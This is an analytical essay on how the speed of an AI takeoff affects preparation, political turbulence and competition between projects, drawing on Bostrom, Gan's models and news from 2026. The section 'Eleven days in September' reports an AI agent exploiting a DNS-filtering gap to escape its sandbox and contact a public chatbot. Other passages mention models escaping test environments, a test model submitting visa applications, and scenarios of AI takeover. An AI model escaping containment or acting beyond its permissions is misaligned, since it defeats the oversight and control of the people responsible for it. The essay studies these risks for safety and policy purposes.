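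MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the ten years. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows ten-million-fold. To allow for delays from experiments and equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold, which still leaves a large margin. However large the margin, extra thinking cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year. They accept that mathematics and computer science would speed up more than drug development or particle physics, but argue that average progress could still reach a century's worth.

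"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" gives a sense of what a moderate takeoff might be like by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The paper's decade isn't a takeoff in Bostrom's sense, because it starts when AI matches human research effort and measures technology instead of intelligence.

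If technology advanced ten times as fast, people would not think, talk or vote any faster, so they would have a tenth of the usual time to respond to each change. Parliaments would keep their timetables, and people would still need time to understand what had changed and to persuade each other what to do about it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest picturing a century of technological change in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

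A little algebra makes the limit clearer. Suppose a response consists of steps that only people or physical processes can complete, which take time *p*, and work that AI can do, which would take people time *q*. If AI does that work *s* times as fast, then:

*L* = *p* + *q*/*s*

*L* never falls below *p*, however large *s* becomes. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within about two days of the genome's publication. The Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine took just over four months to go from the start of its final-stage trial to British authorization. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved about two days. Laws also have a large *p*. If a third of the AI Act's 39 months had gone on drafting and analysis, and AI had done all of that in an afternoon, the Act would still have taken 26 months.

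Some responses, such as those in computer security, have a small *p*. OpenAI's paper on cyber defence, its second on governance, describes AI that helps defenders find and fix vulnerabilities, detect intrusions and answer attacks on a scale that used to be impossible. Attackers can use the same abilities, and OpenAI expects the defenders' advantage to be brief. Responding faster doesn't help much if the problem speeds up just as much.

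MacAskill and Moorhouse think people could also leave some problems for a later, better AI to solve, provided that the AI has the goals its developers intended. They see two kinds of exception. Some problems, possibly including a new weapon, will arrive before such an AI does. Others have solutions that are feasible only in advance, such as agreements to share power after human-level AI arrives, and reforms that make slow institutions faster.

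The example of sharing power is convincing. Countries have a reason to agree on equal shares while none of them knows who will be ahead, but the leader loses that reason once its lead is clear. A superintelligent adviser could draft a fairer agreement later, but it couldn't bring back the uncertainty that would have made everyone sign. This also counts against Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff would make most preparations obsolete. His view seems right for technical safeguards, which people can replace when they find better ones, but wrong for decisions about who holds power.

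Several of the preparations that MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend would reduce *L* directly. They want governments to remove bureaucratic obstacles to using advanced AI, and people to build and test AI tools for decision-making before they need them. They also recommend starting early on laws for new subjects, such as the rights of digital beings and claims to resources in space.

### Choosing a longer takeoff

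Companies and governments could also make a takeoff last longer on purpose. The economist Li Gan (2026) models what they might gain from doing so in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

Unlike Bostrom's takeoff, Gan's "takeoff period" starts with the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, and ends with top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan takes both milestones from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with its figure of 18 months for the period at full speed.

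In the model, capability *F* rises from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI. The laboratory divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety research. More capable AI also does better research, so progress accelerates. *F* reaches 0.5 after about 15 months and 1 three months later.

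The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Its hazard is the chance per month that it happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [*a*(*F*) + *b*(*F*) × speed of progress] × e^(−*z*)

The term *a* is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, which accumulates every month. The term *b* is the danger of training a stronger model, which depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Safety research builds up knowledge, *z*, which reduces both dangers. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−total), where the total is the hazard added up over the whole period. A total of 1.39 gives a probability of 75%.

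Slowing down gives safety research more time, but people also spend more months living with dangerous models.

Under Gan's main policy, the laboratory begins with 12 extra months in which it puts all its computing power into safety research and does not advance capability. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. The takeoff period lasts 30 months, during which customers get nothing. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 2%, or to 8% if the productivity of safety research is only 69% of Gan's central value.

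*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies a similar model to three competing laboratories. Each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, so they race and finish in 18 months, compared with 69 months if they followed a common rule that maximized their joint payoff.

| Policy | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe | Origin of the figures |
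|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, or three laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% | Inputs from the AI Futures Project |
| Government cap on risk, treated as a one-year pause | 30 months | 40% | Probability from the AI Futures Project; the pause is Gan's assumption |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then the original path | 25.5 months | 8% | Model result |
| 12 months of safety research, then the original path | 30 months | 2%, or 8% with less productive safety research | Model result |
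| Common rule for three laboratories | 69 months | 4.1% | Model result |

The results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan says the numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates. The 18 months, the 75% and the 40% are judgments by the AI Futures Project, while the growth of computing power and its division among the three uses are Gan's assumptions. Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

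The 40% matters most, because Gan uses it to work out how productive safety research is. If a one-year pause with ordinary safety work cuts the probability from 75% to 40%, that year must remove almost two thirds of all later hazard. In the model, safety research is 2.74 times as fast when every computer is used for it, and a year at that speed leaves only about 6% of later hazard. The very low probabilities therefore follow largely from the earlier judgment about how much a one-year pause would help. Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in this way.

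If safety research achieved nothing, a longer takeoff could be worse than a shorter one. Extending the takeoff to 30 months by limiting the share of computing power used for capability research would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. This qualifies Bostrom's classes, because a longer takeoff gives people more opportunities to act but only prolongs the danger if they don't use them.

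The timing of a slowdown also matters. With ordinary safety work, a month's pause helps most at the beginning and does harm after about month 16. Capability is only halfway up its scale at month 15. A government that waited until then to be sure that something extraordinary was happening would have about a month left when such a pause would still help.

The 69-month result deserves more scepticism. By the model's formula for arrival dates, laboratories would take that long only if they cut capability research from 50% of their computing power to about 0.06%. Their computing power would meanwhile keep doubling every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold. It is hard to see who would pay for that many chips while the technology barely advanced. Gan also finds that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

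Countries would face a similar problem. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a pause by two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Both keep adding computers during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly broke the agreement could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start but 5.74 months after two years, which leaves the other country less time to find out and react. The agreement stays worthwhile for both through month 18.9. Checking that both sides also do safety research extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement isn't worthwhile for both even at the start.

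The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time are again inputs from the AI Futures Project, and the countries' payoffs are assumptions. Still, all three limits are much shorter than the five-year pause in the same group's Plan A, a proposed US-China agreement. A pause that long would require cheaper monitoring, faster reactions or stronger commitments than in Gan's examples.

These policies lengthen a moderate takeoff but don't make it slow. The common rule may be an exception, because it lengthens the takeoff to 69 months, slightly more than the five years that Bostrom considered too short for a slow takeoff. Extending the takeoff from 18 months to 30 wouldn't leave enough time for another AI Act, which took 39 months. In Gan's model, the benefit comes from what researchers do with the extra year.

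### Eleven days in September

OpenAI has stopped its most advanced work at short notice after an incident described in 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. On 20 September 2026 an AI agent was looking for information inside a sandbox, a computing environment that should have kept it off the internet. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

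OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools, but left ChatGPT and its other public services on. It blocked the gap in two separate layers of protection and decided to start a new training run rather than restart the affected one. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

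Much of this fits Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, in which people rely on what they have already prepared. The monitoring system was running, reviewers were on duty, and the company had the authority to switch off its own experiments. But its engineers also added new protections within days, which goes beyond the simple or preplanned actions Bostrom thinks a fast takeoff might allow.

OpenAI has since made stopping faster. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that the company's research jobs now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, and that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The automatic stop would matter more in the fastest takeoffs, because it doesn't depend on a person noticing the problem. In September, 18 minutes could pass before a person knew that anything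 was wrong, and some of the takeoffs Bostrom calls fast would be over by then.

This case was comparatively easy, however, because the incident was less serious than earlier ones and OpenAI needed nobody else's permission to turn off its own training. Its rival Anthropic had also had models escape from test environments. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training. Bostrom expects this kind of response in a moderate takeoff, with existing staff taking on a new problem.

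OpenAI has since argued for making such decisions routine. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. If governments adopted this, the length of a takeoff would depend partly on how quickly developers could show that the next step was safe. OpenAI also supports international standards for deciding when development should slow down or stop.

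The companies haven't yet agreed on anything that strong. On 29 September, while OpenAI's pause was in force, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan notes that the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up.

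## Why the moderate case was linked with political turbulence

If a takeoff leaves people time to respond, they can use that time to compete to benefit from it. On page 65 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that a moderate takeoff could cause geopolitical, social and economic turbulence as people and groups "jockey to position themselves" to gain from the change.

His argument, which he doesn't set out formally, is roughly that a moderate takeoff lasts long enough for people to see the world changing while there is still something to compete for. They realize that some of them will end up much richer or more powerful than others, and that what they do now may decide who. So workers campaign, investors buy in and governments try to get control of the leading projects. Courts, elections and treaties normally settle such contests, but they weren't designed for this one. People have no time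 to build anything better, so nobody has the authority to end the contest and it continues.

The part of the argument about institutions holds best for takeoffs that last from a few months to two or three years. The argument also assumes that people know a takeoff is happening, and Bostrom thinks they might not.

### Keeping a takeoff secret

News would have plenty of time to get out during a slow takeoff but hardly any during a fast one. Bostrom thinks a moderate takeoff could stay secret while it happened, known only to a few insiders, as in a covert military programme. A company, a small academic team or "nine hackers in a basement" might also keep one secret.

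Secrecy would postpone the turbulence, because people can't protest against AI they don't know about. A company selling digital workers would have to tell its customers about them, but an army could keep a system that designs weapons secret. Mass protests are therefore more likely in a commercial takeoff than in a military one.

Governments might find out before the public does. Bostrom expects that intelligence agencies would be watching the most promising private projects if they already treated an intelligence explosion as a national security priority. The host country, or a dominant foreign power, could then nationalize or close any project that seemed to be starting a takeoff. In chapter 5 he writes that governments would probably try to nationalize any project on their territory that they thought was close to a takeoff. A powerful state might also try to acquire foreign projects through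 espionage, bribery, kidnapping or even conquest, and might destroy a project that it couldn't acquire.

None of this can happen unless the agencies notice, and in 2014 Bostrom saw little sign that they were looking. He thought AI research would be hard to monitor because it needed only a personal computer. Capable researchers leave trails, such as papers and conference talks, so agencies could identify most of them. But a project kept secret from the start could pose as ordinary software development, and only skilled people reading its code could tell what it was for.

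Even a correct warning might achieve nothing. AI could become too controversial for officials to discuss, companies might lobby to protect a profitable business, and leaders might not listen. Bostrom recalls that it took several physicists, including Leó Szilárd and Albert Einstein, to interest President Roosevelt in an atomic bomb, and that Roosevelt still had doubts when the Manhattan Project was at full scale.

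The point about personal computers is out of date, because leading companies now train their models in enormous data centres. In that respect, their work resembles projects to copy a human brain, which Bostrom thought would be easier to monitor because they would need so much equipment.

### A flood of digital workers

In Bostrom's main example of turbulence, cheap, capable digital minds gradually flood the labour market over several years. Some might be emulations, which are software copies of human brains. People who lose their jobs might hold mass protests and press governments to raise unemployment benefits or guarantee every human citizen a living wage. Governments might also impose special taxes or minimum wages on employers who use emulations.

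Some of these policies would need constant revision. Suppose a person costs $20 an hour and a digital worker doing the same job costs $16. A tax of $4 an hour removes the digital worker's price advantage. If running costs halve every year, the tax has to rise to $12 in the second year and $16 in the third. A tax of $20 would cover all later falls in running costs, but it wouldn't be enough if the digital worker also got twice as much done in an hour. A living wage guarantee avoids this problem because it isn't meant to keep people in work, though it still needs funding.

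Bostrom adds that any relief would be short-lived unless support for it were somehow built into "permanent power structures". He doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that workers would lose their bargaining power. A general strike could still bring a country to a halt in the first year of the transition, but by the fifth it might stop very little, and a government could then safely repeal the relief an earlier one had conceded. Workers would therefore have to secure lasting relief early, before most of them had lost anything.

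American old-age pensions are an example of relief that lasted. Congress created them in 1935, six years after the Wall Street crash. Roosevelt wanted workers to pay contributions so that they would feel entitled to their pensions and no later politician could scrap the scheme. It has survived for about 90 years, but it depends on wages, which digital workers would take away. Public ownership of shares in AI companies might work better, because the income would grow as digital workers took over more of the economy. But people would still depend on governments to keep passing the money on.

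### Small groups and radical solutions

Bostrom writes that similar issues could arise in a slow takeoff, but that the rapid change in a moderate one might give small groups special opportunities to gain disproportionate influence. He doesn't describe these groups or explain how they would gain that influence. Upheaval might remove the usual checks. A minister with emergency powers, or a company that owns the only system able to do some vital job, could make decisions that nobody had time to review. A group might also get its way simply because it was the only one with a plan.

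Activists outside government might not benefit. In chapter 5, Bostrom writes that a small group of activists would probably find it harder to affect the outcome once states were actively involved. He suggests that activists who want the most impact plan mainly for cases in which the major players remain fairly unaware, or in which early work could change how those players get involved. So the small groups that gain from a moderate takeoff are more likely to be inside governments and leading projects.

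The number of people who build a system can also differ greatly from the number who control it. About 130,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, most of them building or running its facilities. The American military controlled the project and answered to the government, which answered to an electorate of about a tenth of the world's adults. Nationalizing an AI company could likewise transfer control from a few executives to millions of voters, at least on paper, though in an emergency control might pass only to a few officials.

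Bostrom thinks upheaval could either get in the way of a well-planned response or allow more radical solutions than people would accept in calmer times. For example, a parliament that would normally refuse to debate a living wage for everyone might pass one within weeks if millions of people were protesting in the streets. The same pressure could push through a bad law just as quickly, so it would matter a lot whether anyone had prepared a good one. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a RAND strategy paper that recommends such preparation. It advises the United States to keep its options open and draw up emergency plans for AI crises (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*).

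### Would a fast or slow takeoff be calmer?

Bostrom writes only that moderate takeoffs "could" lead to turbulence. He doesn't measure turbulence or rank the three classes by it. He couldn't have based a ranking on history, because he finds no precedent for a fast or moderate takeoff outside myth and religion. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took far longer.

Consistent with his account, fast and slow takeoffs could also be turbulent. A fast takeoff might involve no politics while it lasted, because it would be over before anyone could organize. But if governments expected one, they would have good reason to fight over it beforehand.

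A slow takeoff could bring more conflict in total because it would last much longer. Industrialization gave people decades to build new institutions, and they spent much of that time fighting over them. English workers were smashing machines in 1811, and British trade unions didn't gain full legal status until 1871.

A simple model helps to show what the comparison depends on. Suppose a takeoff brings a fixed amount of change, *C*, spread evenly over *D* years. Institutions can absorb an amount *a* each year without conflict, and people need *r* years to notice what is happening and organize. Then:

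total conflict = (*C*/*D* − *a*) × (*D* − *r*)

The first bracket is the change each year that institutions fail to absorb, and the second is how long people spend fighting about it. If either is zero or less, there is no conflict. Multiplying out gives *C* + *ar* − *aD* − *Cr*/*D*, which is greatest when *Cr*/*D*² = *a*. If *T* is the length of a takeoff slow enough for institutions to absorb completely, then *T* = *C*/*a*, and the worst duration is:

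*D* = √(*rT*)

If people need a month to organize and institutions could absorb a 50-year takeoff, a takeoff of about two years would bring the most conflict. A ten-year takeoff would bring 86% as much, and a two-month or 25-year takeoff a little over half as much.

With these numbers, a moderate takeoff is the worst, but only because of the model's assumption that slower change causes less conflict each year. If yearly conflict didn't depend on the speed of change, the longest takeoff would bring the most conflict. The result also depends on whether "turbulence" means total conflict or conflict in the worst year. By the second measure, short takeoffs are worse than long ones, provided they last long enough for people to react. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to expect turbulence in a moderate takeoff, but not a good reason to expect less of it in a slow one.

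### Gaining power through ordinary business

Goertzel's *Semihard Takeoff*, from September 2014, describes a takeoff of a few years with much less open conflict. In this scenario, an AI gains power by doing what companies and governments already do, and it may gain that power without seeking it. Once early systems are useful, organizations will want to use them as much as possible for money and prestige.

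In Goertzel's example, the AI bribes the leaders of Azerbaijan. The country sells software, patents inventions and acquires nuclear weapons, but attacks nobody. Goertzel doubts that the United States would risk a world war to stop a peaceful country from being clever and rich.

Bostrom thinks a powerful state might destroy a foreign project it couldn't acquire, and that this is especially likely if the host country lacks an effective deterrent. Goertzel's Azerbaijan has one, so his story need not conflict with Bostrom's view. The story is less convincing about the years when a small country would still be building its nuclear arsenal and other governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

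Goertzel thinks the main danger comes when AI is about as capable as people but still needs their cooperation. He expects it to strike bargains, doing what certain people want in return for what it wants, and some people want things that are very destructive to others. He considers this a known risk, but calls the idea that advanced AI would tend to annihilate humanity a "wild speculation". He would trust a well-designed, self-improving AI more than a national government that owned the smartest near-human AI.

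One reader commented that if an AI rebelled at this stage, it would still have to improve itself many times, and people could see and interrupt this process. That is an advantage of a longer takeoff, but it doesn't help much against misuse, because the people able to switch the AI off may be the ones misusing it. Another reader suggested that some research groups pay less attention to inequalities of power because these are unlikely to kill everyone.

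Bostrom's turbulence and Goertzel's bargains could easily occur together. Groups competing for position would be tempted to make deals with whoever controlled the best AI, or with the AI itself. But in Goertzel's version, people may not object to an AI that is making them rich, so a lack of protests would not be reassuring.

### American politics in 2026

Some events of 2026 resemble parts of Bostrom's account. The leading projects have been less secret than a covert military programme. In August, for instance, OpenAI warned about the hacking abilities of Astra, a model it had not yet released. But the US government still depends on companies to tell it when something goes wrong. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the leaders of a new White House task force warned AI companies not to delay reporting incidents. The task force's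 first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force plans a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks.

Officials also see some models through voluntary reviews. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department has reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A few officials may therefore learn about the most advanced systems before the public does, which is a mild version of the secrecy Bostrom described.

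President Trump calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton leads it, and its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. All four already had other government jobs. According to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026), the charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027.

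Assigning existing officials to a new problem is what Bostrom expected in a moderate takeoff. The personnel chief, Scott Kupor, gave a similar reason for not creating new rules, arguing that rigid legislation could become obsolete immediately. But opponents of regulation often make this argument about technologies unrelated to a takeoff. The administration is also divided. Curi reports that the treasury secretary and Trump's chief of staff have encouraged some oversight, while others, including the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, worry that it would slow development or reduce competition. The task force didn't discuss any new laws at its first meeting, so a shortage of time isn't the only obstacle.

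The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is closer to the struggle between states and projects that Bostrom imagined. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the administration then apparently dropped that threat, and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead. This implied that the military couldn't safely use Anthropic's models, even though the earlier threat had implied that it couldn't do without them.

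Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that Anthropic won in court in August but was still fighting a separate designation under another law. Less than a week later, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) quoted Michael as saying Anthropic was still a designated risk.

This dispute is the best recent example of a small group with disproportionate influence. A few executives tried to limit what the world's most powerful military could do with AI, and the government put heavy pressure on them without nationalizing anything. Michael is also responsible for building the new incident-reporting system, and companies that watched the dispute may hesitate to confide in him, which would increase secrecy. But the dispute was over a contract. Bostrom expected governments to step in because they believed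 a project was close to a takeoff, and Hegseth's demands did not depend on that belief.

The flood of digital workers in Bostrom's example has not happened, and studies conflict on whether AI is costing young people jobs. But politicians and executives are already discussing who should own the proceeds from AI. In June, *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) reported that Trump was exploring government stakes in AI companies. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for leading AI companies to give American sovereign funds 5% of their equity.

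Shares of this kind could provide the lasting relief that Bostrom thought workers would need, and governments could acquire them before most of the losses occurred. But even if the companies paid out all their profits, a 5% stake would replace the lost wages only if those profits were at least twenty times as large as the wages.

Others want the government to go much further. Ackerman (2026) argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that "oligarchs" should not control a technology that threatens people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives. Adam Thierer takes the opposite view in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control or public ownership, for reasons that include protecting jobs and sharing wealth.

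If Thierer is right about the pattern, the politics of 2026 are weak evidence for Bostrom's argument, because much the same disputes would have happened without a takeoff. People also disagree about whether a takeoff has begun. Clark refers to the "next phase of the AI takeoff", as if it were already under way. But current models are far better than most adults at some tasks and worse at others, so it is unclear whether any has reached Bostrom's human baseline. The evidence would be much stronger if a government seized or closed a project because its officials believed that superintelligence was months away.

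## How duration affects competition between projects

Governments and companies can compete over the outcome of a takeoff only while the leading project has close rivals. At the start of chapter 5, Bostrom estimates the number of rivals from the length of the takeoff. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before any other had started its own. In a slow one, several projects could advance together, with none far enough ahead to overwhelm the rest. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

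Suppose a takeoff lasts for a time *D* and the leading project is ahead of the next by a time *L*. The second project starts its takeoff before the first finishes only if *L* is shorter than *D*. Two independent projects are unlikely to be within three days of each other, but they could easily be within thirty years.

### What the leader could gain

The number of projects matters to Bostrom because a project that got far enough ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages large enough for complete world domination. It could then form what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a dominant AI or a democratic world government.

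A project might have this advantage and not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage or been able to get one. Some prominent intellectuals, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead offered to give up its monopoly under the Baruch Plan, which Stalin rejected because other countries could easily have outvoted the Soviet Union and its allies.

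Bostrom expects an AI to hold back less than a government would. States don't usually risk all their territory for a small chance of a huge expansion, but an AI's goals might make such a gamble worthwhile. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty can then exclude the other twenty-five. A single unified AI doesn't have this problem. With a large enough technological lead, a takeover might also involve few losses, because the leader could disarm everyone else without a war.

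### Six technology races

To find out what leads are plausible, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
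| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

If takeoffs had leads like these, a second project would never start during a takeoff lasting a few days and would always start during one lasting several decades. In a one-year takeoff, three of the six leads would be long enough for the first project to finish before a second one started.

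The gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb with fusion reactions in 1953, nine months after the first American test, but Bostrom counts 36 months, to the first "true" Soviet fusion bomb in 1955. The one-month gap in human spaceflight ends with Alan Shepard's flight, which didn't reach orbit. John Glenn reached orbit in February 1962, ten months after Yuri Gagarin.

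Six races between the same two countries are also a small sample, and bombs and rockets need factories that software doesn't. Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer comparison. British intelligence had discovered two of the main ideas in public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics found them in 1976 and 1978. Large software projects might be closer still, but companies release software in instalments, which makes it hard to say when one caught up with another.

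Past technology races show that leads of months or years can survive a determined effort to catch up, even though followers knew the technology was possible and often had help from spies and published information. But being first in one race didn't guarantee being first in the next. The Soviet Union reached space first but trailed the United States by five years on separately aimed warheads.

Adding competitors shortens the first project's lead less than one might expect. If projects' finishing dates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one year, the expected gap between first and second is 13.5 months with two projects, 6.4 months with ten and 4.3 months with a hundred. Bostrom makes the same point without these figures, and thinks there would probably be only a handful of serious contenders anyway.

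### Why the last stretch matters most

Bostrom then points out that the key question is how close together the projects are when they finish, not how many take off at once.

In Bostrom's example, a takeoff lasts a year. The leading project takes nine months to get from the human baseline to the crossover, after which its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The next project starts its takeoff six months after the leader, so the two overlap for half a year, but the leader finishes three months before the follower reaches the crossover. Bostrom concludes that the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage and could use it to disable its competitors.

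The example generalizes easily. Suppose both projects take time *a* to get from the human baseline to the crossover and time *b* to get from there to the end. The leader finishes at *a* + *b*, and the follower reaches the crossover at *L* + *a*. So the leader finishes before the follower's crossover if:

*a* + *b* < *L* + *a*, or *L* > *b*

The time before the crossover cancels out, so the total duration doesn't matter. The lead only has to be longer than the last stretch.

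| Baseline to crossover | Crossover to end | Lead | Leader finishes | Follower's crossover | Leader finishes first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 3 months | 6 months | Month 12 | Month 15 | Yes |
| 9 months | 3 months | 1 month | Month 12 | Month 10 | No |
| 3 months | 9 months | 6 months | Month 12 | Month 9 | No |
| 11.5 months | 2 weeks | 1 month | Month 12 | Month 12.5 | Yes |
| 30 years | 3 months | 6 months | Month 363 | Month 366 | Yes |
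| 3 days | 4 days | 1 day | Day 7 | Day 4 | No |

The first four takeoffs all last a year but don't all have the same result. The thirty-year takeoff is slow by any definition, yet the follower still hasn't reached the crossover when the leader finishes. Bostrom's initial analysis works well for fast takeoffs, because the last stretch can't be longer than the whole takeoff and even a one-month lead would be longer than that. It is much less reliable for slow takeoffs, because most of the progress might come at the end.

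A follower that has passed the crossover could still be far behind the leader. In Bostrom's model from Box 4, capability takes 18 months to grow from the crossover level to a thousand times that level. When the leader gets there, a follower on the same curve but seven months behind has reached only about three times the crossover level. A follower one month behind has reached about 25 times that level.

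The follower will reach the leader's current level of capability in *L* months, however large the gap, unless the leader stops it. Whether the advantage is decisive therefore depends on what a superintelligence could do in that time. If it needed two years to build a defence against nuclear missiles, a six-month lead might not be enough to dominate a nuclear power.

Researchers have barely studied how long such things would take. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), an essay by the research group Epoch AI, proposes choosing a specific technology, making explicit assumptions about the AI, and estimating how long the AI would need to develop it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that robots could build and that might double in size in a matter of weeks. Bostrom skips this step in his example and treats finishing well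 ahead as enough.

### Copying the leader

Bostrom's example also assumes that the lead stays at six months. The follower could shorten it by copying the leader, but would have to gain more than three months to reach the crossover before the leader finished.

Bostrom thinks copying works best for a follower that isn't too far behind, because a distant follower may not understand the leader's advances or may lack the technology they depend on. He also thinks an AI could keep secrets better than a company, because it has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe. But a thief could carry the whole AI away on a portable drive.

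A common way to copy AI today is distillation, training one model on the output of another, usually stronger, model. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that Chinese organizations were using American models in increasingly sophisticated ways (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping unauthorized distillation, said the practice was rapidly closing the gap between Chinese and American AI (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026).

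Leaders can also slow their followers down. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), Chinese models are coming out later because OpenAI and Anthropic have made distillation harder and new American rules restrict Chinese companies' access to data centres abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

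Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's output, might help competitors much less during a takeoff than it does now. If a company kept its best model for its own research, competitors would have no output to train on and would have to steal the model or rediscover its methods.

### Could one project outpace the world?

Hanson doubts that one project could get so far ahead. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he responded to Bostrom's book by asking how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could become better at improving software than everyone else put together.

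Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of good software modules. A project that wanted to be much better at innovation in general would need better versions of most of them. He thinks this is far more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce. Better software makes it easier to write more software, but it helps outsiders too. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them to pay for its growth.

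He compares Bostrom's scenario to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and using it to make everyone in town bow down. Industry actually required thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

In his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson added that very uneven technical advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A reader replied that the first two probably go together, because an AI that could improve itself would produce a sudden and broad advance. If so, the combination is more likely than the rarity of each suggests.

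Hanson's claim that no single improvement would raise intelligence in general has not held up well. Larger language models have tended to get better at mathematics, programming and translation together, without anyone writing a module for each. His expectation that many parties would share in the progress has held up better, since several companies now have models of similar ability.

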